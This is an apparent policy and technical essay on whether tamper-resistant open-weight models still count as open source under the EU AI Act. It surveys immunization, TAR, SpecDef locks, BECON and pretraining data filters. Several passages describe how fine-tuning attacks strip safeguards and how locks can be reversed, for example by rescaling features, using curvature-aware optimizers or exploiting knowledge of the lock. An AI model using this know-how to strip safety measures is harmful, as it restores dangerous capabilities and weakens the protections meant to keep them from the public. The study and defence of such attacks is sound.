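However, the Commission uses the same phrase about access in paragraph 79, where it seems to cover more than licence terms. Anyone must be able to obtain the model without payment "or other restrictions", but the developer may take reasonable security measures such as verifying users. Verification is a practical obstacle to downloading the model, whether or not the licence mentions it, so the Commission would hardly have needed to make an exception for it if "other restrictions" covered only licence terms. Paragraph 81 has no such exception. On this broader reading, hardening restricts modification, the safety motive does not excuse it, and the example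 model loses the exemption.

The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail. The Act requires a licence "that allows for" modification, and non-binding guidelines cannot add a condition to it. The Commission may also have mentioned verification only to reassure developers. The broader reading would deny the exemption to every model that has been through ordinary refusal training, because that training also puts a small obstacle in a user's way, and it is hard to believe that the Commission meant this.

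The exemption's purpose also matters, because the Court of Justice usually considers a law's purpose alongside its wording. The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from the Act's preamble: open models contribute to research and economic growth, and publishing the weights and related information already makes them transparent. The example model is about as transparent as an ordinary one. If it resists modification only in weapons-related biology, companies can also build on it for nearly everything else. A global lock leaves the weights public but makes them much less useful to anyone who wants to adapt them.

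*Red Teaming AI Policy* describes the exemption as an exchange in which developers get lighter regulation for giving the public something useful. It counts restrictive licences and missing documentation among the ways developers can take the benefit while giving little back. A locked model under a generous licence would fit that description well, particularly if the developer locked it to keep competitors from adapting it.

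### Safety terms that restrict usage

In paragraph 84 of the guidelines, the Commission says that a licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but may include specific terms restricting use in areas where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate to the risk and use objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. A licence that forbids work on biological weapons could therefore count as open-source under the Commission's interpretation while failing criterion 6. Paragraph 84 is hard to reconcile with paragraph 80, where the Commission says that a licence should allow use with no restrictions except those on attribution and sharing under comparable terms.

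Paragraph 84 allows restrictions on *usage*, which the Commission describes as a separate right from modification. Read literally, the paragraph would let a developer forbid people to run a model to design a pathogen, but not forbid them to fine-tune it on virology. Anyone may run the example model for any purpose, but hardening impedes further training. Paragraph 84 would therefore not help its developer if hardening did count as a restriction under paragraph 81.

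A less literal reading is that fine-tuning a model for weapons work is one way of using it in a dangerous area. If a developer may prohibit the whole activity, it would be strange for the developer to lose the exemption for making one step of it harder. But a developer who relied on this argument would presumably have to meet paragraph 84's other conditions. The risk from biological weapons is grave, and the hardened weights work the same way for every user, which helps show that the restriction doesn't discriminate. Proportionality is harder to show. The Commission allows a restriction where "such use" would be dangerous, and the vaccine laboratory's use is not, so the developer would have to justify any difficulty the restriction causes the laboratory. A global lock would surely fail to meet the conditions, because the hospital training on discharge summaries poses no comparable risk.

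### Weights that people can actually modify

Paragraph 91 gives an opponent of hardening a better argument, because it concerns what the developer publishes instead of what the licence permits. It requires the weights and accompanying information to be public in a format, and with enough clarity and detail, "that enables access, usage, modification, and distribution". This requirement is most obviously aimed at practical failings, such as publishing weights in an undocumented file format. On that reading even a locked model complies, because hardened weights come in the same kind of file as ordinary ones and standard software can load and change them.

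But the Commission could also ask whether the published material enables modification in practice. The example model would probably still pass, since the hospital can fine-tune it and nothing in paragraph 91 suggests that every modification must be possible. A global lock is meant to make fine-tuning fail for nearly everyone, and if it works, the release is much harder to describe as enabling modification. Of the conditions in the guidelines, this one seems most likely to distinguish global locks from domain-limited resistance.

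The duty to publish information may also cause problems for developers whose locks rely on secrecy. In paragraph 92 the Commission requires at least an account of the model's capabilities and limitations. Resistance to learning virology is arguably a limitation that users need to know about before they pay for training. A developer whose lock changes the architecture would have to describe that change too. A lock like that of Rosati and colleagues fails against an attacker who knows enough about it, so complying with the Act could make it easier to defeat.

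### Keeping a trainable version for approved users

A developer might release the hardened weights to the public and offer the ordinary weights to approved laboratories. This would make an exception for legitimate users possible again, but charging for the ordinary weights could endanger the exemption. The European Commission says in an FAQ that it treats all versions one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. A TAR-hardened model and its ordinary predecessor would therefore legally count as one model, while a filtered model and an unfiltered one would count as two because they come from separate training runs.

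In its guidelines, the European Commission considers a developer to be charging for a model if academic use is free but commercial users must pay. It does not object to paid "premium versions" with advanced features, as long as free use and access remain guaranteed. A pharmaceutical company that paid for the ordinary weights could be buying a premium version, or paying for the freedom to modify that the licence was supposed to give it for free. The second description seems more accurate when the developer made the model hard to modify. Lending the ordinary weights to vetted laboratories without charge would avoid the payment problem.

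The Act puts few duties on users who undo the hardening themselves. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Fine-tuning attacks use a tiny fraction of that. A user who removed the example model's safeguard and published the result would therefore normally have no duties under this part of the Act. However, the threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that restoring a model's ability to help with weapons meets that test, however little computing it takes.

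### What a developer would lose

Losing the exemption would be a modest setback for the developer of a model without systemic risk. The developer would have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and provide information to companies that build the model into their products. A developer outside the EU would also have to appoint a representative there. Even exempt developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. None of these duties would prevent the release of a hardened model, and a cautious developer could write the documentation without waiting for the meaning of "other restrictions" to be settled.

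Wrongly claiming the exemption has become riskier since the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office still prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those are not enough. There seems to be no public decision on hardened weights yet. The Commission has promised to review the July 2025 guidelines regularly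 but does not appear to have revised them.

Many developers probably have more basic problems with the exemption than hardening. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, suggests that publishers may be mistakenly relying on the exemption. It cites earlier findings that fewer than half of the models on the site had a documentation page and that datasets often lacked a licence.

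Nobel and colleagues propose that the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, treat misleading claims of openness as deceptive trade practices, possibly using the Open Source AI Definition as a benchmark. A company that advertised a hardened model as open source would then need to know whether the definition requires only permission to modify the model or also the practical ability to do so.

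Among the largest models, those with systemic risk never get the exemption. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks even if they harden the model. The European Commission says that safety measures may make a systemic risk acceptable, but that the model still presents the risk. To contest the classification, a provider must show that the model would pose no systemic risk even without its safeguards. A provider that had filtered its training data might argue that the missing knowledge is a fact about the model's capabilities, not a safeguard. That argument would rarely be enough, because a model this large could pose systemic risks unrelated to biology.

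These providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Measure 5.1 of the code, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), commits them to appropriate safety measures throughout a model's lifecycle. Those who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also recognise that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk. Neither passage mentions tamper resistance. But a provider that publishes its weights cannot rely on filters that users can switch off, so if tamper resistance becomes reliable, the Commission could reasonably come to expect it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) already urges open-weight developers to build safeguards into the model itself, while acknowledging that the methods are at an early stage. Providers in this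 class do not have an open-source exemption, so they would not lose one by adding such safeguards.

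## Whether resistance can be confined to one domain in theory

The case for calling a hardened model open is strongest when the model resists training in only one domain. Researchers who call hardening "immunization" have studied mathematically when this is possible. Their results suggest that a developer can slow one kind of learning without slowing another if the two have little in common. This is much harder when they overlap, as vaccine research and weapons work do.

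### Four conditions for a hardened model

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions for a successful defence. Let M be the ordinary model, M* the hardened one, and M*(t) the hardened model after t steps of fine-tuning. The conditions use two scores: "harm", which might come from a classifier that detects toxic text, and "skill", which measures performance on useful tasks. In slightly simplified notation:

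- Resistance, in its strong form, means that harm(M*(t)) ≤ φ for every t, where φ is the most harm the developer will accept. In its weak form, the inequality only has to hold up to some number of steps, which the developer makes as large as possible.
- Stability means that skill(M*) ≈ skill(M) on a reference set of harmless tasks, before any fine-tuning.
- Generalization means that a model hardened with one sample of harmful data, D, also resists training on a different sample, D′.
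- Trainability means that skill(M*(t₁)) ≈ skill(M(t₂)) after training on any harmless dataset, where t₁ and t₂ differ by no more than a small tolerance ε.

Strong resistance would hold against an attacker with unlimited computing time. Weak resistance only has to hold until the attacker's budget runs out. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, and if they are right, weak resistance is the realistic aim. Resistance must also generalize, because the developer won't have the attacker's data. Generalization can be modest, as when a model hardened with some toxic comments resists training on others, or ambitious, as when it also resists learning to answer dangerous questions. The researchers leave open how much ambitious generalization to expect.

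### Trainability and the freedom to modify

Of the four conditions, trainability is the closest to the freedom to modify. One problem with applying that freedom to weights is that fine-tuning always takes some effort, and nobody has agreed how much is reasonable. Trainability avoids this problem by comparing the hardened model with an ordinary one, so hardware costs and the user's lack of skill affect both equally. Somebody still has to choose ε, but that is a narrower decision.

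The condition does not fully match the open-source freedom to modify. It covers only harmless datasets, whereas the open-source definitions cover modification for any purpose. It is also limited to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, though people modify models in other ways too. Finally, it counts training steps rather than cost, so a lock that made each step slower without adding steps would satisfy the condition but still make the hospital pay more.

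Rosati, Wehner and colleagues treat trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can train is still protected against attackers. But they warn that without trainability, people who only want to do harmless training would create strong social pressure to undo the defence. Trainability therefore matters for safety as well as for freedom. Sakamoto and colleagues note that one person could recover an unlocked model and distribute it to everyone else. If a lock gets in the way of hospitals and software companies, many more people with the skills to remove it have a reason to do so, and an attacker can download the result.

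### Slowing one task by changing curvature

The clearest theory of resistance limited to one domain concerns the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss on some task is ½(x² + 10y²), which is lowest when both are zero. The loss curves ten times as sharply along y as along x. The ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest, called the "condition number", is therefore 10.

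Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, moves each weight downhill by an amount proportional to the slope. With step size s, each step multiplies x by 1 − s and y by 1 − 10s. A large s would shrink x quickly, but above 0.2 it makes y overshoot by more each time, and training diverges. The best fixed step size is s = 2/11, which shrinks both weights to 9/11 of their previous size at every step. Cutting the distance to the solution to 1 per cent of its initial value then takes about 23 steps, since (9/11)²³ is just under 0.01.

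If the 10 is replaced with 1,000, the step size must stay below 0.002 to keep y from diverging, so x barely moves at each step. Even the best fixed step size leaves 999/1,001 of the distance after each step, and reaching 1 per cent takes about 2,300 steps. In general, this fraction is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the condition number. For large κ, the number of steps is roughly proportional to κ.

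In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) defined immunization using the condition number. They analysed a simple form of fine-tuning in which the user freezes most of the model and trains only a final linear layer on the numerical features that the frozen part outputs. A model counts as immunized if its features make the condition number much higher for the harmful task and no higher for the original one, and if it still performs well on the original task.

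Rescaling a model's features can slow training on a harmful task while speeding it up on a harmless one. Suppose there are two features, A and B. In the harmful data, the variance of A is ten times that of B, and in the harmless data, the variance of B is ten times that of A. With a squared-error loss and features that vary independently around zero, both tasks start with a condition number of 10. The developer then multiplies feature A by about 3.2, which raises its variance tenfold. The harmful task now has a condition number of 100 and takes about 230 steps, while the harmless task has a condition number of 1 and takes one step.

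But if A is the more variable feature in both datasets, the same change raises both condition numbers to 100. Shrinking A would help the harmless user and the attacker equally. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that when the main directions of variation in the two datasets line up in the same order, no feature extractor can maximise the condition number for one task and minimise it for the other.

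Their experiments used harmless stand-ins for harmful tasks. On a dataset of house sales, predicting plot size was the permitted task and predicting sale price the forbidden one. Their method raised the condition number about 19-fold for price and cut it to about a twentieth for plot size. A cruder method, designed only to make the forbidden task harder, raised the number 90-fold for price but also 72-fold for plot size. Without a deliberate effort to protect the permitted task, most of the slowdown affected that task too. On image-recognition networks, the full method again separated the two tasks, although one older network's accuracy on its original task fell from 68 to 62 per cent when recognising car models was the forbidden task.

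The definition protects only the task the model was originally trained on, whereas trainability covers any harmless dataset. The theory therefore guarantees nothing to a user who wants to train the model on a third task. The slowdown also depends on the attacker using plain gradient descent. In the two-feature example, an attacker could just divide A by 3.2 again. Newton's method, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues suggest as a test of such defences, uses the curvature to choose each step and reaches the minimum of the two-weight loss in one step at any condition number. Exact Newton steps require far too much computation for a large language model, but the example shows that a high condition number doesn't impede every training method.

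### Locks on every task

A global lock uses much the same mathematics but does not try to spare any domain. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) presented an early version of SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues described fully in 2026.

Each layer of a model contains a grid of weights that stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of these amounts, in a few layers, by 10,000 or more. It inserts an extra layer next to each altered layer to shrink the result by the same factor, so the model's answers do not change. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions on how the layers fit together, the sharpest curvature of the loss must rise with the stretching. Fine-tuning therefore diverges unless the user takes steps too small to have a useful effect.

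Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five layers of an eight-billion-parameter model with a multiplier of 10,000. Training it on biothreat material then broke down within about a dozen steps at every learning rate they tried. Three training algorithms that partly account for curvature also failed at high enough multipliers. Ordinary benchmark scores moved by about one point or less, even with a multiplier of a billion. So the model can meet the stability condition almost perfectly while failing trainability completely. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that preventing training on all data is a limitation, and suggest that future work might tie particular directions of stretching to particular kinds of data. That would limit the resistance to specific domains, but they have not built it.

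The 2025 work compares training locks to digital rights management (technical measures that stop people from copying films and games) and to the laws against circumventing it. The comparison is unfortunate for open source because, if such a law covered a training lock, a user who removed the lock might break the law even though the model's licence allows every modification.

Sakamoto and colleagues' formal definition of a locked model is close to the opposite of trainability. It requires that, for every task and every level of performance, reaching that level takes at least a fixed multiple of the computing hours needed with the ordinary model. If that multiple is large, the model will also take much more computing to train on harmless data.

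Their own lock relies on the fact that training a model takes more memory than running it. When a model runs, the computer can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but training has to keep those outputs in memory to work out how to adjust the weights. The lock replaces blocks of the model with much deeper stacks of thin layers that give nearly the same output. Training then needs far more memory, while running the model takes only slightly more computing resources. The researchers say the lock restricts only fine-tuning and leaves people free to inspect the model and move it between machines.

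The resistance is built into the architecture because the obvious alternatives fail. If the developer scales one layer up and the next down, an attacker can see the imbalance in the weights and reverse it. If the developer instead uses training to search for weights that are hard to train, the search meets the same difficulty that the developer wants to create for an attacker. In a small test with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, no run found weights that had the desired properties and preserved the model's behaviour, although such weights exist.

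*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) describes training a model around a secret mask, which marks the subset of weights that an authorised user should update. People without the mask can still fine-tune the model, but with clearly worse results on standard language tasks. A release that included everything except the mask would still fail the Open Source Initiative's standard of equal ability, because the model is easy to modify only with the mask.

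A global lock has one advantage over domain-limited resistance. The developer doesn't need to decide in advance what counts as harmful, and an attacker can't bypass the lock by choosing unexpected data.

### Plateau regions

Later work suggests that changing the condition number is not enough to slow even the harmful task. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that Zheng and colleagues relied on an upper bound, which limits how slow training can be but not how fast. At a condition number of 10, the bound guarantees that the distance to the optimum will fall to 1 per cent of its starting value only after 88 steps, but training with the best fixed step size gets there in 23.

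The speed of training also depends on the starting point. Take the loss ½(x² + 1,000y²) again. If only y is wrong, a step size of 0.001 reaches the solution in one step, despite the condition number of 1,000. Training is slow only when x is wrong, because the loss is nearly level in that direction. Nguyen and colleagues proved a lower bound on the loss that remains after a given number of steps. A large condition number makes this bound high, but steep slopes along the way weaken it. A developer therefore wants the released weights to sit on a "plateau" for the harmful task, where the loss is high but almost flat.

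Their method, BECON, tries to create both properties while hardening the model. To create the plateau, it simulates one small step of harmful training and penalises any fall in the harmful loss. To raise the condition number, it estimates the curvature from small batches of harmful data and pushes the highest and lowest estimates further apart. In one test, users sent a fine-tuning service 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. After this fine-tuning, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 24 per cent of malicious prompts. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20 per cent, creating the plateau alone reduced it to 10 per cent, and doing both reduced it to under 4 per cent.

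The results on trainability were fairly good. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a hardened version of Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model, on three harmless tasks and compared it with an unhardened version. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews was almost the same, at 93.5 per cent for the hardened model and 93.9 for the unhardened one. Accuracy at sorting news stories by topic was higher with hardening, at 88.5 per cent against 84.1. Accuracy on mathematics problems was lower, at 16.0 per cent against 18.2, a loss of about an eighth. The researchers accept that trainability is not fully preserved across tasks.

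The resistance was weak in the formal sense. After five passes through purely harmful data, the model gave harmful answers to 1 per cent of malicious prompts, rising to 27 per cent after 20 passes. After 100 passes the figure was 53 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for a model hardened with TAR. BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, as its developers acknowledge.

### Where harmful and harmless tasks overlap

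Film reviews and news stories have little in common with harmful requests, so BECON's results don't help much in predicting how the vaccine laboratory would fare. Nguyen and colleagues also tested their method on biology, but they used general Wikipedia text, rather than harmless text from related science, to preserve the model's other abilities.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) identifies the assumption that developers can target a dual-use topic such as synthetic biology for removal. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), dangerous and benign work in such fields share vocabulary and reasoning, and changes meant to affect one also affect the other through shared weights. Both papers are about removing knowledge rather than blocking its return, but the problem is presumably similar. If harmful and harmless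 training would adjust many of the same weights in the same directions, an obstacle to one would also impede the other.

Defence and attack can be closely related in computer security. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, divides the work on each of 430 software flaws into three phases: analysing the flaw, writing a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and writing an exploit that turns it into an attack. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, the proof of concept only crashes the program, whereas an exploit would do something like run the attacker's code. A defender needs the analysis to write a patch, and often needs the proof of concept to check that the patch works. An attacker needs much the same knowledge before writing the exploit. Resistance that covers all three phases would therefore obstruct defenders, but if it covered only the exploit,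 an attacker could still teach the model most of the job.

In the linear theory of Zheng and colleagues, the curvature of a squared-error loss depends only on the inputs in the training data, not on the answers. If a defender trains on vulnerable programs labelled with the right kind of patch, and an attacker trains on the same programs labelled with the right kind of attack, the condition number is identical for both, whatever the developer does to the features. Real language models are not linear, and BECON uses the answers as well as the inputs, so some separation may be possible in practice. That separation would have to come from the difference between a patch and an attack, because everything else is the same.

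Indirect evidence suggests that current models do not draw this distinction well. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined legitimate security questions that models refused to answer. The numerical representation of a prompt's meaning predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a list of suspicious keywords scored only 0.57. A question about how a piece of malware survives a restart has nearly the same meaning whether the person asking wants to remove the malware or write it. The study measured refusal rather than resistance to training, but a developer who hardens a model has to start from the same representations.

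Dangerous abilities may also be combinations of harmless ones. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that models may combine apparently harmless information for harmful purposes. This makes the four conditions hard to satisfy together. Suppose one harmless dataset teaches laboratory technique and another teaches the genetics of viruses. Trainability requires the model to learn from each. If the combined dataset also counts as harmless, the model must learn from that too, and an attacker can use permitted training to gain some of the abilities the resistance was meant to block. If the combination counts as harmful, then harm is not a property of individual documents, and the developer can't define it by sorting documents into harmful and harmless.

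Generalization and trainability conflict for a related reason. A developer hardens the model with a limited sample of harmful data, but the resistance must extend to harmful data outside that sample. The further it extends, the more likely it is to affect neighbouring harmless work. Existing methods may generalize too little. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, mostly on image models, and found that the protection depended heavily on the particular data and training settings the developer had simulated. Changing either often let the model relearn the forbidden ability nearly as well as an unprotected model. Such narrow resistance would probably interfere little with a vaccine laboratory's work, but it would not stop many attackers.

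The same paper requires a hardened model to remain adaptable to tasks "unrelated" to the harmful one, which is a weaker condition than the 2024 one. A model could meet this weaker condition and still be useless to the vaccine laboratory, because the laboratory's work is plainly related to the harmful task.

A developer could also separate users rather than tasks. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, trained small models that behave differently when a user rearranges about 5 per cent of the weights according to a secret key. One model recalled all 400 invented biographies from its private training data with the key, and none without it. Another learned Spanish only in its keyed form. A vaccine laboratory with the key could use virology knowledge that the public could not get from the same published file. However, the largest model had only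 650 million parameters, and the tasks were stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The key is meant to protect what the developer has put in the restricted tier, not to stop the public from teaching the model virology with their own data. As with a secret mask, users without the key would also lack something the developer has.

### Who defines the harmful set

Whether or not the method uses a key, someone has to decide which data to restrict. In the 2024 conditions, the developer chooses the harmful data, the measure of harm and the threshold φ. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of harm is contentious and may favour some groups over others. They also suggest that later work might extend the approach to fields that are risky without being explicitly harmful, including health, law and finance, in which case the hospital's discharge summaries could be wrongly restricted.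 Open-model advocates also object to the definition of harm on political grounds, for the same reasons.

In practice, researchers often use fairly rough methods to draw the line. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which concerns knowledge that a model already has, sorts sentences about computer security into "practical" offensive operations and conceptual or defensive discussion. Its keywords for practical text include basic processor instructions, such as "push" and "call", and the names of tools, such as the network scanner nmap. But malware analysts routinely read those instructions, and administrators use nmap to check their own networks. The researchers included defensive security questions in the material they wanted to preserve, which should reduce the damage, but the initial sorting still depends more on how technical a sentence is than on how someone would use it.

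The mathematics does not require the "harmful" task to be harmful. Zheng and colleagues used house prices and car models, and Li and colleagues include painting in the style of Van Gogh. A developer could use the same methods to make a model resist learning a rival company's programming language, and the result would meet the four conditions.

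## What experiments show about fine-tuning hardened models for harmless work

Researchers could fairly easily test whether hardening makes the hospital's fine-tuning harder. They would fine-tune a hardened model and an ordinary one on the same discharge summaries, then compare how much and how quickly each learned. Few studies have tested the trainability condition in this way. Most measure how much general knowledge a model lost when its developer hardened it, or whether the safeguard survives some harmless training. Both results matter to users, but a model could do well on both and still be slow to learn anything new.

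Nguyen and colleagues came closest to measuring how quickly hardened models learn harmless tasks. They trained hardened and ordinary versions of Llama-2-7B on the same three tasks, but they reported accuracy only at the end of training.

### Self-destructing models and TAR

One of the earliest experiments used a very small language model. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a released model to be no more useful for a harmful task than a blank one with random weights. They measured its usefulness roughly as follows:

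gain(n) = best score from the released weights − best score from random weights

The attacker trains both on the same n examples and may try many training settings. If the gain is zero or less, starting from the released weights does not reduce the amount of data the attacker needs. Researchers could apply the same measure to harmless work. A model that left users' freedom intact would show as large a gain there as an ordinary model.

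The researchers hardened BERT-tiny with a dataset of professional biographies. The "harmful" task was to identify the person's gender, and the permitted task was to identify their profession. They replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a blank model could identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy after ten biographies. The hardened model learned the harmful task about as badly as a blank one, however many examples it had. Simulating 16 steps of training during hardening was enough to achieve this, even though the attackers in the tests trained for up to 1,000 steps.

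The hardened model learned the permitted task from a few examples better than the ordinary BERT-tiny did, but it had a head start because the hardening procedure included training on professions. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours their method, and take it only as evidence that weights with both properties exist. They did not test whether users could fine-tune the model for tasks not used in the hardening. This gap matters most for open source, because a developer can't know in advance what people will want to do with a model. They also left compute requirements to later work, so the experiment doesn't measure learning speed.

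Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a much larger model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and made a separate version for each of three blocked subjects. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, leaving out the subjects closest to the blocked one. For the blocked subjects they used other four-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column is an average over up to 26 attacks.

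| Blocked subject | General knowledge, ordinary model | General knowledge, TAR model | Blocked subject, ordinary model | Blocked subject, TAR model after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological security | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 28.6 |

The resistance was impressive for 2024, although it was much weaker in later tests with other training settings. Hardening also lowered general knowledge scores by 7.5 to 12.6 percentage points, on subjects that the developers did not intend to block. Anyone who downloaded the biology version for legal or historical work would start from a less knowledgeable model.

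Only part of that loss came from making the safeguard hard to remove. In the biology version, the ordinary safeguard that TAR starts from alone reduced the general-knowledge score from 67.3 to 59.7 per cent. Training against simulated attacks accounted for the remaining five points. A user who objects to the first loss would have the same objection to a model whose safeguard was easy to remove.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested harmless fine-tuning on economics texts. After two passes through the texts, the biology version's score on high-school economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, and the chemistry version's rose from 58.6 to 62.8. Scores on the blocked subjects changed by two points or less. The researchers concluded that strong tamper resistance can be compatible with harmless changes to a model. The result shows that a TAR model can learn something, but they reported no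 ordinary model trained on the same texts, so it is unclear whether one would have gained about the same five points or twice as many. They also did not report how quickly the models learned the harmless task. Economics is also far from virology, so the vaccine laboratory could not conclude much from the result.

The economics texts presumably contained no blocked material, which users of a TAR model have to keep out of their training data. The developers' own experience suggests that this is hard. After first releasing the paper, they discovered that the dataset they had used to preserve general abilities contained a significant amount of the material they were trying to block. They cleaned the dataset and trained new models. If they could miss this in their own data, a hospital with thousands of clinical notes could easily miss it too.

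They also tried to make refusals durable, with a worse trade-off. After attacks, the TAR model still complied with 63.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary refusal-trained model. Even before any attack, its score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3, a drop that users would notice.

### Filtering the training data

The loss of general knowledge is much smaller when the developer never teaches the model the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an ordinary model of the same architecture, trained on the same amount of text, so the effect of the filter is fairly easy to isolate.

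Their blocklist had 6,178 terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers on biology relevant to weapons. The strict filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, roughly 35 million documents or 8.4 per cent of those in the main phase of training. The milder filter used the classifier only in a shorter final phase, where it reduced removals from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text to make up the difference.

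On four general benchmarks, the ordinary model averaged 56.1 per cent, the strictly filtered model 55.5 and the mildly filtered one 57.9. Differences this small probably mean little, and the mildly filtered model scored highest. On MMLU alone, the scores were 44.9, 43.2 and 44.8, in the same order. Filtering lowered accuracy on four-choice questions about biothreats from 43 per cent to about 35, and on a version that did not present the options side by side, from 36 per cent to roughly the level of guessing. Filtering reduced general knowledge far less than TAR did, though the comparison is imperfect because these models had less knowledge to lose.

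The filtered models were also the most durable that the researchers tested. They resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as many steps as the safeguards added after training withstood.

The general benchmarks don't cover everyone's needs, however. When O'Brien and colleagues divided MMLU by subject, they treated two groups as harmless knowledge that a model should keep, one of 53 non-biological subjects and one of high-school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the biothreat questions. That is reasonable for checking that the filter spares unrelated knowledge. But the vaccine laboratory would mostly want to know about virology, where the experiment can't separate harmless knowledge from the kind the filter was meant to remove.

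### Harmless documents that the filter removed

In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of those on the target subject, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were on that subject. About a third of the test documents were on the subject. The proportion in ordinary web text is surely much lower, so the share of flagged documents that were wrongly flagged was probably higher in real use.

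Even after the classifier had restored many documents, the milder filter still mistakenly removed a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic had cut short, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about obfuscating code. The medical documents it removed are a more serious loss. They include a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, and an answer about making the antibiotic amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria.

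A random sample of the blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells". Any paper on how an inactivated vaccine affects memory B cells would therefore fail the strict filter, even though it describes how the body protects itself. Other terms in the sample, such as "immunosuppressive therapies", could appear in a hospital's records. A hospital fine-tuning the filtered model might therefore start from one that knows slightly less medicine, and the gap could easily go unnoticed in a benchmark score averaged over dozens of subjects.

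O'Brien and colleagues accept that the filter has a high rate of false positives and may affect the model in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem. That seems plausible for text about basketball and oil prices, but less clear for vaccine papers, where part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as harmless.

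### How the filtered models responded to further training

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless Wikipedia text, using the same settings as in their attacks. The filtered models learned nothing more about biothreats, while a safeguard added after training quickly failed. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants to keep filtering's protection, but the researchers were checking whether dangerous knowledge came back and did not measure how well the models learned from the new text.

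They did make one side-by-side comparison, for a different reason. They suspected that the filtered model might do badly on biothreat questions because it had seen fewer quizzes, rather than because it lacked the knowledge. To check, they trained the ordinary model and the mildly filtered one on nearly 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents and tested both again. The scores, in per cent, changed as follows:

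| Benchmark | Ordinary model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 45.7 → 43.6 | 44.7 → 41.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.6 → 75.7 | 76.7 → 76.2 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 51.9 → 61.6 | 54.1 → 61.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.2 → 55.7 | 55.8 → 55.7 |

The two models finished within about half a point of each other on every benchmark except MMLU, where the filtered model started one point behind and finished two points behind. If filtering had made the model generally hard to train, the gap would probably have been larger on LAMBADA, where both models improved a good deal. However, this is weak evidence about trainability, which the researchers hadn't designed the exercise to measure. Both models got worse at MMLU, so the training apparently taught them little about the subjects MMLU tests. The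 scores also come only from before and after training, and the models could have improved at different speeds in between.

No comparable test exists for the vaccine laboratory, but the attack results suggest what it would face. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers from PubMed, the public database of biomedical research. A laboratory might well fine-tune on similar papers. One of the biothreat test questions asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a biologist would normally want to know. The researchers report that a filtered model learned little from these papers, and a legitimate user who trained it on them would get roughly the same result. Making the safeguard more effective would therefore further limit this user's freedom to modify the model.

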